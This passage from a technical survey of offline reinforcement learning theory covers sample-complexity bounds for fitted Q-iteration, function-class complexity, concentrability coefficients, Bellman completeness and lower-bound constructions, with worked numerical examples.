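In the earlier backup example, the true backup is 5.32 and the label noise has variance 0.1296. A candidate that predicts 5.42 has an error of 0.1, so $Z$ has mean $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and standard deviation $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. Telling it apart from the true backup takes roughly $(0.072/0.01)^2 \approx 52$ transitions. For a candidate with an error of 0.01, the mean is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.0072, so it takes about 5,200. A squared error 100 times smaller therefore requires 100 times more transitions. If the standard deviation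 had stayed at 0.072, it would have required 10,000 times more. The label noise largely cancels when two similar functions are compared on the same transition, so small differences between them are easier to detect than the noise level suggests.

Writing $e$ for $\|\hat f-g\|_\mu^2$ and $\ell$ for $\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$, Bernstein's inequality and the union bound give

$$e \le \sqrt{\frac{8Q_{\max}^2\,e\,\ell}{n}} + \frac{2Q_{\max}^2\,\ell}{3n}.$$

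The unknown error appears on both sides. Solving this quadratic inequality in $\sqrt e$ yields

$$\|\hat f-g\|_\mu^2 \le \frac{10\,Q_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Statisticians call $1/n$ the fast rate and $1/\sqrt n$ the slow rate. Suppose we want a root-mean-square error of at most 1% of $Q_{\max}$, with a class of a million functions and a failure probability of 1%. The slow-rate bound guarantees this with 3.7 billion transitions and the fast-rate bound with 1.8 million. Both bounds apply to the same algorithm, so the difference comes only from the proof.

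### When the class misses the target

If $\mathcal{F}$ does not contain $g$, the proof has to compare candidates with $f^\dagger$. The variance of the loss difference is then at most $4Q_{\max}^2\|f-f^\dagger\|_\mu^2$. A candidate can be as close to $g$ as $f^\dagger$ is and still lie on the other side of it, so this variance need not shrink below the order of the approximation error. The resulting bound has the form

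$$\|\hat f-g\|_\mu^2 \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} + c\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}\,\Delta} + c\,\Delta,$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ is the approximation error, $\Delta$ is the fast-rate estimation error and $c$ is a constant. The middle term falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. But $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}\Delta}$ is a geometric mean, so it never exceeds the larger of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ and $\Delta$. Chen and Jiang point out that this distinguishes their result from earlier ones, in which a slow term could dominate.

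*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) proves a bound of this form for finite-horizon fitted Q-iteration. The bound assumes $n$ i.i.d. transitions for each of the $H$ steps and approximate Bellman completeness, meaning that each step's class contains a function within squared distance $\epsilon$ of the backup of any function in the next step's class.

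They also show that a small function class alone doesn't guarantee success. Suppose the goal is a function close to its own Bellman backup, and the class contains a function with small Bellman error but is not complete. For any algorithm and any number $S$ of states, there is an environment with one action and a class of only two functions in which the expected Bellman error of the function the algorithm returns exceeds the smallest in the class by at least a constant times $\min\{1, \sqrt S/n\}$. With $10^{12}$ states, $n$ has to reach about a million before this lower bound starts to fall, although $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is only 0.69.

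The difficulty comes from the variance term in the loss when labels and predictions use the same function. If a simulator supplies two independent next states for every state-action pair, half the squared difference between the best values at those states is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and the algorithm can subtract it from the loss. Duan and colleagues prove that minimising the corrected loss works without completeness. When states are continuous, a replay buffer rarely has two next states for the same pair, so analyses of replay usually need completeness or something like it.

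### From finite to infinite classes

Even a small neural network can represent infinitely many functions, which makes $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ infinite, but many of these functions are nearly identical. The covering number $N(\eta)$ is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within $\eta$ of one of them.

Suppose a network has $p$ weights between $-1$ and $1$, and changing every weight by at most $h$ changes the output by at most $\Lambda h$. A grid with spacing $2h$ has about $1/h$ values for each weight, and so about $(1/h)^p$ combinations. With $h = \eta/\Lambda$, these combinations cover the class to accuracy $\eta$, so $\ln N(\eta)$ is at most about $p\ln(\Lambda/\eta)$. The finite-class proof applies to the grid functions, and replacing each network with its nearest grid function adds an error proportional to $\eta$. The resulting bound therefore has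 $p\ln(\Lambda/\eta)$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$.

Fan and colleagues prove such a bound for a round of fitted Q-iteration. For any $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\|Q_{k+1}-TQ_k\|_\mu^2 \le (1+a)^2\,\omega(\mathcal{F}) + \frac{C\,Q_{\max}^2}{a\,n}\ln N(\eta) + C'\,Q_{\max}\,\eta,$$

where $\omega(\mathcal{F})$ is the largest squared approximation error over all targets that the class can generate, and $C$ and $C'$ are constants. A small $a$ keeps the multiplier of the approximation error close to 1 but enlarges the estimation error. They choose $a = 1$ and $\eta = 1/n$.

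The sample loss depends only on a function's values at the sampled points, so a cover needs to be accurate only at those points, not at every possible input. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) uses such a cover and bounds the covering number using the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. To extend this to real-valued functions, assign each point a threshold and label the point by whether the function's value is above it. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way using one fixed choice of thresholds. Linear functions of $v$ features have pseudo-dimension $v$.

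A theorem of Haussler bounds the covering number of a class of functions with pseudo-dimension $v$ and values between 0 and $B$ by $e(v+1)(2eB/\eta)^v$, however many sample points there are. With $v = 10$ and $B = 1$, the logarithm of this bound is about 66 for $\eta = 0.01$ and 89 for $\eta = 0.001$. An infinite class can therefore be about as hard to learn as a finite one with $e^{66}$ members.

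Munos and Szepesvári use this to bound the error of an algorithm that learns one value per state instead of one per action. In each round, the algorithm draws $N$ independent states from a fixed distribution, and a simulator generates $M$ independent next states for each state and action. For each action, the algorithm averages the reward plus discounted next value over the $M$ samples, and it uses the largest average as the state's label. This label is biased upwards because the maximum of several noisy averages tends to exceed the maximum of their means. $M$ has to grow with $N$ to remove the bias.

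For squared loss, the estimation part of their root-mean-square error falls as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n = NM$ and logarithms are omitted. They compare this with ordinary regression, where a similar proof gives $n^{-1/4}$ and a sharper one gives $n^{-1/2}$, the slow and fast rates for squared error. They suggest that sharper proofs could improve their rate to $n^{-1/4}$, and that learning Q-functions could close the remaining gap to $n^{-1/2}$ but would require a larger function class. With a Q-function, the maximum is inside each label, so the label's mean is exactly $T\bar Q$.

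### Global and local Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity, which Liu and colleagues use for their replay analysis, avoids choosing an accuracy $\eta$. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, to each sample point, and measure how well the class can match the signs:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(X_i)\right].$$

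A class with a single function has complexity 0 because the signs average out. If a class can produce any pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ on the sample, its complexity is at least 1, and $n$ transitions give almost no information about which function is right.

Duan and colleagues bound the squared Bellman error, averaged over the $H$ steps, by $\epsilon$ plus a constant times

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F}_h) + H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(H/\delta)}{n}},$$

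where $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the class for step $h$. Both terms typically fall as $1/\sqrt n$, which is the slow rate. The reason is that $\mathcal{R}_n$ takes in every function in the class, including those so far from the target that a small sample would rule them out.

Local Rademacher complexity takes in only the functions within squared distance $r$ of $f^\dagger$. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is at most $\sqrt{2dr/n}$. The critical radius $r^*$ is the value of $r$ at which this upper limit equals $r$ itself, so $r^* = 2d/n$. At squared distances well above $r^*$, random fluctuations are small compared with the real difference in loss, and the sample can tell a function from $f^\dagger$. Below $r^*$ it cannot. Duan and colleagues show that the estimation error is then of the order of

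$$\Delta = H\sum_{h=1}^H r_h^* + \frac{H^2\ln(H/\delta)}{n},$$

which restores the fast rate. Their limits for particular classes, with function values of at most $H$, are as follows.

| Class | Global complexity, at most | Critical radius, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | $2H\max\{\sqrt{\ln\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/n},\ \ln\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/n\}$ | $2H\ln\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/n$ |
| Linear in $d$ features | $H\sqrt{2d/n}$ | $2d/n$ |
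| Linear, using at most $k$ of $d$ features | $cH\sqrt{\kappa\,k\ln d/n}$ | $c^2\kappa\,k\ln d/n$ |

The result for sparse linear functions assumes that the features have a Gaussian distribution, and $\kappa$ is large if some small groups of features are nearly redundant. If only 10 of 10,000 features matter, $k\ln d$ is 92, so a learner that doesn't know which ten they are needs far less data than the 10,000 features suggest. Kernel methods can use infinitely many features. For these, the critical radius depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the kernel, which measure how much the functions can vary in each direction:

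$$r^* \le 2\min_j\left(\frac{j}{n} + H\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i>j}\lambda_i}\right).$$

If the eigenvalues after the first $j$ are negligible, the class behaves like a linear class with $j$ features.

For neural networks of a fixed size, Fan and colleagues use a covering bound from the textbook literature. A network with $L$ hidden layers and $k$ nonzero weights, none above 1 in absolute value, satisfies

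$$\ln N(\eta) \le (k+1)\ln\frac{2(L+1)D^2}{\eta},$$

where $D$ is the product, over all layers after the input, of the layer's width plus one. The squared estimation error is therefore of the order of $k/n$, up to logarithms. Since the network cannot grow, the total error stops falling when it reaches the approximation error.

### Choosing the size of the network

To reduce the error to zero, the network has to grow with the data, but a larger network has a larger estimation error. The best size depends on how smooth the target is. In what follows, $s$ stands for smoothness and no longer for a state. Roughly, a function has smoothness $s$ if its derivatives up to order $s$ are bounded. (The exact definition, Hölder smoothness, also covers fractional values of $s$.)

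Divide a $d$-dimensional input space into small cubes with sides of length $h$, and approximate the function in each cube with a polynomial. The number of cubes is about $p = h^{-d}$, and the error of each polynomial is of the order of $h^s$, or $p^{-s/d}$. ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of their input and zero, can imitate such piecewise polynomials with a number of weights roughly proportional to $p$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two errors add up to

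$$\underbrace{p^{-2s/d}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\frac{p}{n}}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The sum is smallest, up to a constant, when the two terms are equal, which happens at $p = n^{d/(2s+d)}$. The squared error is then $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, and the root-mean-square error is

$$n^{-s/(2s+d)}.$$

For $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, the rate is $n^{-1/7}$, so halving the error takes $2^7 = 128$ times as many transitions. The network should then have 32 times as many weights, since $128^{5/7} = 32$. The squared approximation and estimation errors both fall by a factor of four.

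The amount of data needed grows quickly with the input dimension. With $s = 2$, halving the error takes 8 times the data in two dimensions and about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ times in a hundred. DQN's input has 28,224 pixels, and halving the error for a generic function of that many inputs would take $2^{14{,}114}$ times the data. Any useful guarantee therefore has to rely on the target having a simpler structure than a generic function.

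Each round's target also depends on the function class. $T\bar Q$ is the backup of a network from $\mathcal{F}$, so a larger class allows more targets, some of which could be harder to approximate. Munos and Szepesvári show that a smooth environment prevents this. Suppose the mean reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance between states, and the next-state distribution by at most $L_P$ in total variation, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The backup of any function bounded by $Q_{\max}$ then changes by at most $L_r + \gamma Q_{\max}L_P$ per unit of distance, however rough the function is, because the backup averages over next states.

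### The theorem of Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues combine these elements in their main theorem. They assume that states lie in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, that there are finitely many actions, and that the backup of every network in the class is smooth or a composition of smooth functions. The depth of their networks grows as a power of $\log n$, and the number of nonzero weights grows as $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ times such a power. After $K$ rounds with $n$ new i.i.d. transitions each, the average gap between $Q^*$ and the Q-function of the final policy is at most of the order of

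$$|A|\,(\log n)^{b}\,n^{-s/(2s+d)} + \frac{\gamma^{K+1}R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $b$ is a constant. The order of the statistical term also hides a factor that depends on $\gamma$ and on a concentrability coefficient. The second term falls geometrically with the number of rounds, so for large $K$ the statistical term decides the error. According to Fan and colleagues, the exponent matches the best that any method can achieve in the worst case over all functions of smoothness $s$ in $d$ dimensions, a result that Stone proved for regression in 1982.

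High-dimensional inputs are manageable when the target applies several smooth functions in sequence and each component depends on only a few outputs of the previous step. The rate for each step then depends on the number of inputs to its components, and the slowest step determines the overall exponent. A later step with smoothness below 1 slows the rates of earlier steps because it magnifies their small errors. The most favourable example is a sum of functions of one variable each. With $s = 2$, its error scales as $n^{-2/5}$ for any number of inputs, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times the data, compared with 128 times for a general function of 10 inputs with the same smoothness.

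Halgryn and colleagues consider another kind of simplicity, in which the inputs or intermediate results lie near a low-dimensional set. They measure the set's dimension $d$ by how fast the number of small cubes needed to cover it grows as the cubes shrink. Many pixel combinations never occur on a game's screen, so $d$ may be far below the number of pixels. They also treat fully connected networks, whereas Fan and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights. For a network of width $W$ and depth $L$, the squared approximation error is of the order of $(WL)^{-4s/d}$ and the logarithm of the covering number is of the order of $(WL)^2$, up to logarithms. Here $(WL)^2$ takes the place of $p$ in the balance above, and the resulting rate is the same for i.i.d. data but slower for correlated data.

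The smoothness assumption is harder to justify for deterministic environments, where the backup does not average over random next states. Fan and colleagues argue that it can still hold, since a ReLU network has a limited slope and so does its backup. But their argument is incomplete, because the limit on the slope can rise as the network grows, while the theorem keeps the smoothness constants fixed as $n$ increases.

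### How loose the bounds are

These bounds are usually far too large to predict how much data a real network needs. In the theorem of Munos and Szepesvári, for instance, the number of sampled states that guarantees an estimation error of $\epsilon$ for squared loss is

$$128\left(\frac{8Q_{\max}}{\epsilon}\right)^4\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln(32N_0)\right),$$

where $N_0$ is a covering number. For an error of 10% of $Q_{\max}$ and a failure probability of 1%, this is at least 42 billion. It applies even when the class has only one function and $N_0$ is 1, in which case the algorithm has nothing to learn and needs no data at all.

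The covering bound for networks is also loose. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has 68,864 weights. With a million transitions and $\eta = 1/n$, the upper bound on $\ln N(\eta)$ is 2.7 million, so $\ln N(\eta)/n$ is 2.7. If the estimation bound's constant is 1, the bound then exceeds $Q_{\max}^2$, which is more than the squared error of always predicting zero. Reducing the bound to a root-mean-square error of 10% of $Q_{\max}$ would take about 310 million transitions, not counting approximation error.

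The logarithmic factors in the theorem of Fan and colleagues can be larger still. For $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, the number of weights in their construction includes a factor of $13^{13}$, about $3 \times 10^{14}$. They assume that $n$ is large enough for this factor to be at most a power of $\log n$. If the hidden constants are 1, that power must be at least 12.7 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, which puts the exponent $b$ above 50. The factor $(\log n)^b$ is then above $10^{60}$, while $n^{-1/7}$ is about 0.14.

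The bounds are loose partly because their proofs use inequalities chosen for simplicity. They also have to hold for every target in the class and for the least favourable distribution of data, while a real round has one target and one distribution. Counting weights treats all settings of the weights alike, although gradient descent from a given starting point may reach only a small share of them. However, the bounds omit the optimisation error, which can make them too optimistic for DQN.

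The usual reply is that the bounds show which quantities matter and how the data requirement changes with them. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj test their bound this way on synthetic tasks that satisfy its assumptions. With 200 transitions per task, the error fell as they added tasks, and with five tasks it fell as they added transitions. The error grew polynomially with the horizon. They describe the experiments as checks of qualitative scaling, and the results fluctuated noticeably between runs. Curves this noisy are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, especially since a sharper proof could give $1/n$.

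A quantity can also appear in an upper bound only because of how the proof works, but a matching lower bound shows that it matters. Stone's result shows that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable for the hardest functions of a given smoothness. It does not establish how hard the backup in a particular game is to estimate, and some functions in the same class, such as sums of one-variable functions, can be much easier.

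## From regression error to the quality of the learned policy

A regression bound limits the Bellman error of one round, averaged over the data. An agent needs a policy that collects a lot of reward, and this policy may visit states that are rare in the data. To relate the regression error to the policy's reward, suppose that every round of fitted Q-iteration uses transitions from the same distribution $\mu$, that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that training starts from $Q_0 = 0$.

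### How errors build up over rounds

Since $T$ leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, the error of a new Q-function splits as follows:

$$Q_{k+1}-Q^* = (Q_{k+1}-TQ_k) + (TQ_k-TQ^*).$$

Here $Q_{k+1}-TQ_k$ is the Bellman error of the round, and $TQ_k-TQ^*$ is what remains of the previous error after a backup. In any next state, the maximum values of $Q_k$ and $Q^*$ differ by at most the gap between the two functions at the action where the larger of the two is highest. The size of the remaining error is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the average of these gaps over next states.

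Let $\nu$ be any distribution over state-action pairs, and let $\nu_j$ be the distribution $j$ steps later if the agent always takes those highest-valued actions. Write $\mathbb{E}_\nu|g|$ for the average absolute value of a function $g$ under $\nu$. Applying the split $K$ times gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu|Q_K-Q^*| \le \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^j\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_j}|Q_{K-j}-TQ_{K-j-1}| + \gamma^K Q_{\max}.$$

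The Bellman error of the last round has weight 1, and an error made $j$ rounds earlier has weight $\gamma^j$, because each later backup discounts it by $\gamma$. The last 22 rounds account for 90% of the total weight when $\gamma = 0.9$, and the last 230 do when $\gamma = 0.99$. If no average Bellman error exceeds $e$, the weighted sum is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

The usual proof for value iteration tracks the largest error over all state-action pairs, so it doesn't involve distributions. But Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that regression does not control this error. A pair that makes up one millionth of the data can have an error of $Q_{\max}$ and still add only $0.001\,Q_{\max}$ to the root-mean-square error.

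### From values to decisions

After the last round, the agent takes the action $\hat a$ with the highest value under $Q_K$, while the best action is $a^*$. Since $Q_K(s,\hat a)$ is at least $Q_K(s,a^*)$, the loss from this decision satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,\hat a) \le \big[Q^*(s,a^*)-Q_K(s,a^*)\big]+\big[Q_K(s,\hat a)-Q^*(s,\hat a)\big].$$

Suppose the true values of two actions are 5.32 and 5.00, and $Q_K$ underestimates the better action by 0.2 and overestimates the worse one by 0.2. The estimates are then 5.12 and 5.20, so the agent chooses the worse action. It loses 0.32, which is within the limit of 0.4.

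The shortfall of the final policy $\pi_K$ is the discounted sum of such losses over the states that $\pi_K$ visits. The discounts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K Q_{\max}\right).$$

Here $e$ must bound the average Bellman error under all the distributions that occur in the argument. These distributions depend on $\pi_K$ and the intermediate Q-functions, which are unknown before training, so the standard analysis requires a bound under every distribution that any policy can produce.

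### Concentrability and the change of measure

The concentrability coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which $\nu(s,a) \le C\mu(s,a)$ holds for every state-action pair and every distribution $\nu$ that some policy produces at some time step. Chen and Jiang include policies that act at random or change from step to step. If some policy can reach a pair that never occurs under $\mu$, $C$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

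By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Applied to the density ratio and the error, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu|g| = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\nu}{\mu}\,|g|\Big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{\nu}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]} \le \sqrt{C}\,\|g\|_\mu.$$

The last step holds because the average of $(\nu/\mu)^2$ under $\mu$ equals the average of $\nu/\mu$ under $\nu$, which is at most $C$. So the average error under any policy's distribution is at most $\sqrt C$ times the root-mean-square error under the data distribution.

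Replacing the average ratio with the largest one can make the bound much looser. Suppose a pair makes up 1% of a policy's visits and 0.01% of the data, and the proportions agree closely everywhere else. The largest ratio is 100, so under the final bound the error can grow by a factor of up to 10. The average ratio under $\nu$ is only 1.98, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step alone gives a factor of 1.41.

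Covering state-action pairs is much easier than covering whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with an environment with one state and two actions, where the data-collecting policy picks each action with probability 1/2. Any given sequence of 100 actions has probability $2^{-100}$, so a method that has to find matching sequences in the data would need about $2^{100}$ sequences. The density ratio for state-action pairs, however, is at most 2.

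If $\mu$ is uniform over all pairs, $C$ can be as large as the number of pairs, but some environments with huge state spaces allow a small $C$. Chen and Jiang consider environments in which a few hidden states generate everything the agent observes, such as a grid world shown as images. They prove that some mixture of policies, followed by a uniformly random action, yields data with $C$ no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. For a grid of 100 cells and four actions, this bound is 400, regardless of how many different images there are.

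### The number of transitions fitted Q-iteration needs

Assume Bellman completeness, so that $\mathcal F$ contains the backup of each of its functions. The fast-rate bound for one round then gives a squared Bellman error of at most $10\,Q_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$ for a fixed target. Chen and Jiang reuse one batch in all rounds, so the targets depend on the data. They solve this by requiring the bound to hold for every target that the class can generate. With $|\mathcal F|$ possible targets and $|\mathcal F|$ candidates for each, the union bound covers $|\mathcal F|^2$ pairs, which at most doubles the logarithm. The shortfall is then at most

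$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{10\,C\,Q_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F|^2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\gamma^K Q_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

More rounds make the last term as small as desired without any new data. With $R_{\max} = 1$, reducing it to 0.1 takes 73 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,215 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Setting the first term equal to $\epsilon$ and substituting $Q_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ gives

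$$n = \frac{40\,C\,R_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F|^2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| $C$ | Moving from the data to the policies' distributions multiplies the error by $\sqrt C$ |
| $\ln(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert^2/\delta)$ | The union bound covers all targets and candidates |
| $1/\epsilon^2$ | The squared regression error falls as $1/n$ |
| $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Labels can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ |
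| $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Bellman errors add up over the rounds |
| $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Losses add up over the decisions of the final policy |

Chen and Jiang's formula contains only $(1-\gamma)^4$ because they measure the shortfall as a fraction of $Q_{\max}$. For a fixed shortfall in units of reward, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by one million if $C$ stays the same. With $C = 10$, a million candidate functions, a failure probability of 1%, rewards of at most 1 and a shortfall of at most 1, the bound rises from 13 billion to 13 quadrillion transitions.

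These numbers are a worst-case guarantee, so a particular environment may need far less data. The derivation assumes that errors always add up and never cancel. When the task is only to evaluate a fixed policy, Jiang and Xie can keep track of the signs. If a Q-function $f$ estimates the policy's return, the estimate's error is exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $f$ minus its backup over the pairs that the policy visits. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average. Their bound for evaluation scales as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ in units of reward, so the same change in $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by ten thousand.

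### Why the data have to cover the environment

Chen and Jiang prove that without a limit on $C$, learning can require an infeasible number of samples, even if the learner chooses the data distribution. Their environment is a tree in which every action leads to a new branch, and the agent receives a reward only at a leaf, after about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 at every leaf except one, where the probability is slightly higher. Finding that leaf requires sampling nearly all the leaves. With two actions, there are about a million leaves at $\gamma = 0.95$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

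The obstacle is the large concentrability coefficient $C$, not the function class. Chen and Jiang give the learner a class that contains $Q^*$ for every possible position of the good leaf, and another that contains all the necessary backups. With $10^{30}$ leaves, the logarithm of the size of the class is only 69. But any data distribution gives at least one leaf probability $10^{-30}$ or less, and some policy reaches that leaf with certainty, so $C$ is at least $10^{30}$. Concentrability is therefore a condition on the environment as well as on the data, and better exploration can't always make $C$ small.

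### What Bellman completeness does

Completeness removes the approximation error from every round. Chen and Jiang also treat classes that are only approximately complete. If the class misses some backup by a root-mean-square error of $b$, the bound on the shortfall grows by

$$\frac{2\sqrt C\,b}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With rewards of at most 1, $b = 0.01$ and perfect coverage ($C = 1$), this adds 2 to the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$, where $Q_{\max}$ is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds 200, twice $Q_{\max}$, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

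Realizability, a more familiar condition from supervised learning, here requires only that the class contain $Q^*$. It isn't enough for fitted Q-iteration. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the evaluation version of the algorithm can diverge even with unlimited data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the correct function.

Two states are enough to see how this happens. The state *start* leads to the state *loop*, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The class gives *start* the value $\theta$ and *loop* the value $2\theta$, so the correct function is $\theta = 0$. Half of the data come from each state. The backup of the current function is $2\gamma\theta$ in both states, and the next parameter $\theta'$ minimises

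$$(\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2+(2\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2,$$

which gives $\theta' = 1.2\gamma\theta$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each round multiplies the parameter by 1.08, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds. Coverage is excellent, since $C$ is at most 2. The problem is that the backup gives both states the same value, and the class can't represent that unless $\theta$ is zero.

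Enlarging the function class can destroy completeness, whereas in supervised learning it never worsens the best approximation of the target. A class containing only $Q^*$ is complete, because $Q^*$ is its own backup, but adding a single function $f$ makes the class incomplete unless the backup of $f$ is $Q^*$. Jiang and Xie count this loss of completeness among the reasons why choosing a function class for learning from fixed data is so difficult.

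Completeness does hold in some structured environments. It holds, for example, when the transition probabilities have the form $P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s')$ for known features $\phi$ and the mean reward is linear in the same features. The expected next value is then $\phi(s,a)\cdot\sum_{s'}\psi(s')V(s')$ for any value function $V$, so every backup is linear in $\phi$ and the class of all linear functions of $\phi$ is complete. Chen and Jiang also consider the class of functions that treat the states in each group as identical. This class is complete if and only if the states in each group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Jiang and Xie write that the nature of the completeness assumption is still debated.

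### Why a class that contains the optimal Q-function is not enough

Another algorithm would succeed in the two-state example. Because the environment is deterministic, the learner can minimise the squared gap between a function and its own backup without the variance problem, which gives $\theta = 0$ immediately. Chen and Jiang conjectured that in random environments no algorithm can always learn efficiently from good coverage and realizability alone. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

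In the construction by Foster and colleagues, only the first decision matters. One action leads to a state with a known reward in every later step. The other leads to a random state in a hidden subset of the intermediate states, which they call planted. From there the agent moves with probability $\alpha$ to an end state X, where the reward is 1 per step, and otherwise to an end state Y, where the reward is 0. No policy can reach the unplanted states, but they occur in the data. They lead to an end state Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. The reward at Z is $\alpha/\beta$ per step, so planted and unplanted states have the same value.

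The learner has to tell two kinds of environment apart:

| | Share of planted states | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Known reward |
| Kind 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Intermediate states |

The data contain all intermediate states equally often and no rewards from Z. In both kinds of environment, 1/8 of the transitions from intermediate states lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y, so these frequencies do not distinguish the two kinds. The kinds differ only in the joint outcomes of repeated visits to the same intermediate state. For example, two visits to one state both end in X with probability 1/32 in kind 1 and 1/16 in kind 2. If there are very many intermediate states, the data rarely include the same one twice.

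Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states. With fewer samples, its shortfall is at least a constant fraction of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in some environment of the family. This holds even though $C$ is at most 16 and the class consists of two functions, one of which is the correct Q-function for every policy. Completeness fails because the backup of the wrong function takes different values in planted and unplanted states. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted subset, so the logarithm of its size would grow linearly with $S$.

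This construction relies on data from states that no policy can reach, which a replay buffer never contains. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data that come from a mixture of policies. Up to constants, the required number of samples is then at least the smallest of

$$\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\qquad 2^{C/32},\qquad 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The difficulty now comes from reachable states that are much more common in the data than under the policies that matter. Adding variety to a buffer can therefore make learning harder if the function class is realizable but meets no stronger condition.

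A stronger coverage assumption can replace completeness. According to Foster and colleagues, an algorithm by Xie and Jiang needs only realizability, provided that no state-action pair leads to a state with probability more than $C$ times that state's share of the data. This is a severe restriction. In a deterministic environment, every state that can follow another must make up at least $1/C$ of the data, so there can be at most $C$ such states.

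### Covering all policies or one good policy

Concentrability as defined above concerns all policies, including very bad ones. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with single-policy concentrability,

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^*$ is the discounted distribution of the pairs that the optimal policy visits. If an expert collected the data, $C^*$ is close to 1, while $C$ is infinite if there are actions that the expert never takes.

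Plain fitted Q-iteration can fail when only $C^*$ is small. Suppose a single decision has eleven actions. The data contain 1,000 records of a good action with a mean reward of 0.8 and one record of each of the other ten, whose rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With a probability of 99.9%, at least one of the ten records has a reward of 1, so that action's estimated value is 1. The greedy policy then takes such an action and earns 0.3 less on average than the good action would. Here $C^*$ is 1.01 and $C$ is 1,010. In longer problems, the error spreads to earlier states because the maximum in each label tends to select overestimated actions and the backup passes on their values.

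Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the value of each state-action pair, with a larger penalty for pairs that have fewer records. If the penalty is one divided by the square root of the number of records, the lucky action's value falls from 1 to 0, while the good action's falls only from 0.8 to 0.77, so the greedy policy chooses the good action. The filter in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* has a similar effect because it removes next values at pairs that are rare in the data.

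The guarantee for such methods needs only $C^*$ because the errors that matter all lie on the optimal policy's path. With large enough penalties, the estimated value of the starting state is at most the true return of the greedy policy, so that policy's shortfall is at most the optimal value minus the estimate. Unrolling this gap along the optimal policy's path bounds it by twice the discounted sum of penalties at the state-action pairs on that path. This sum is small if the data cover those pairs well. Poor coverage elsewhere does no harm, because the penalties keep the agent away from actions whose values are uncertain. Plain fitted Q-iteration has no protection against overestimates, so its guarantee requires bounding errors wherever a policy might go.

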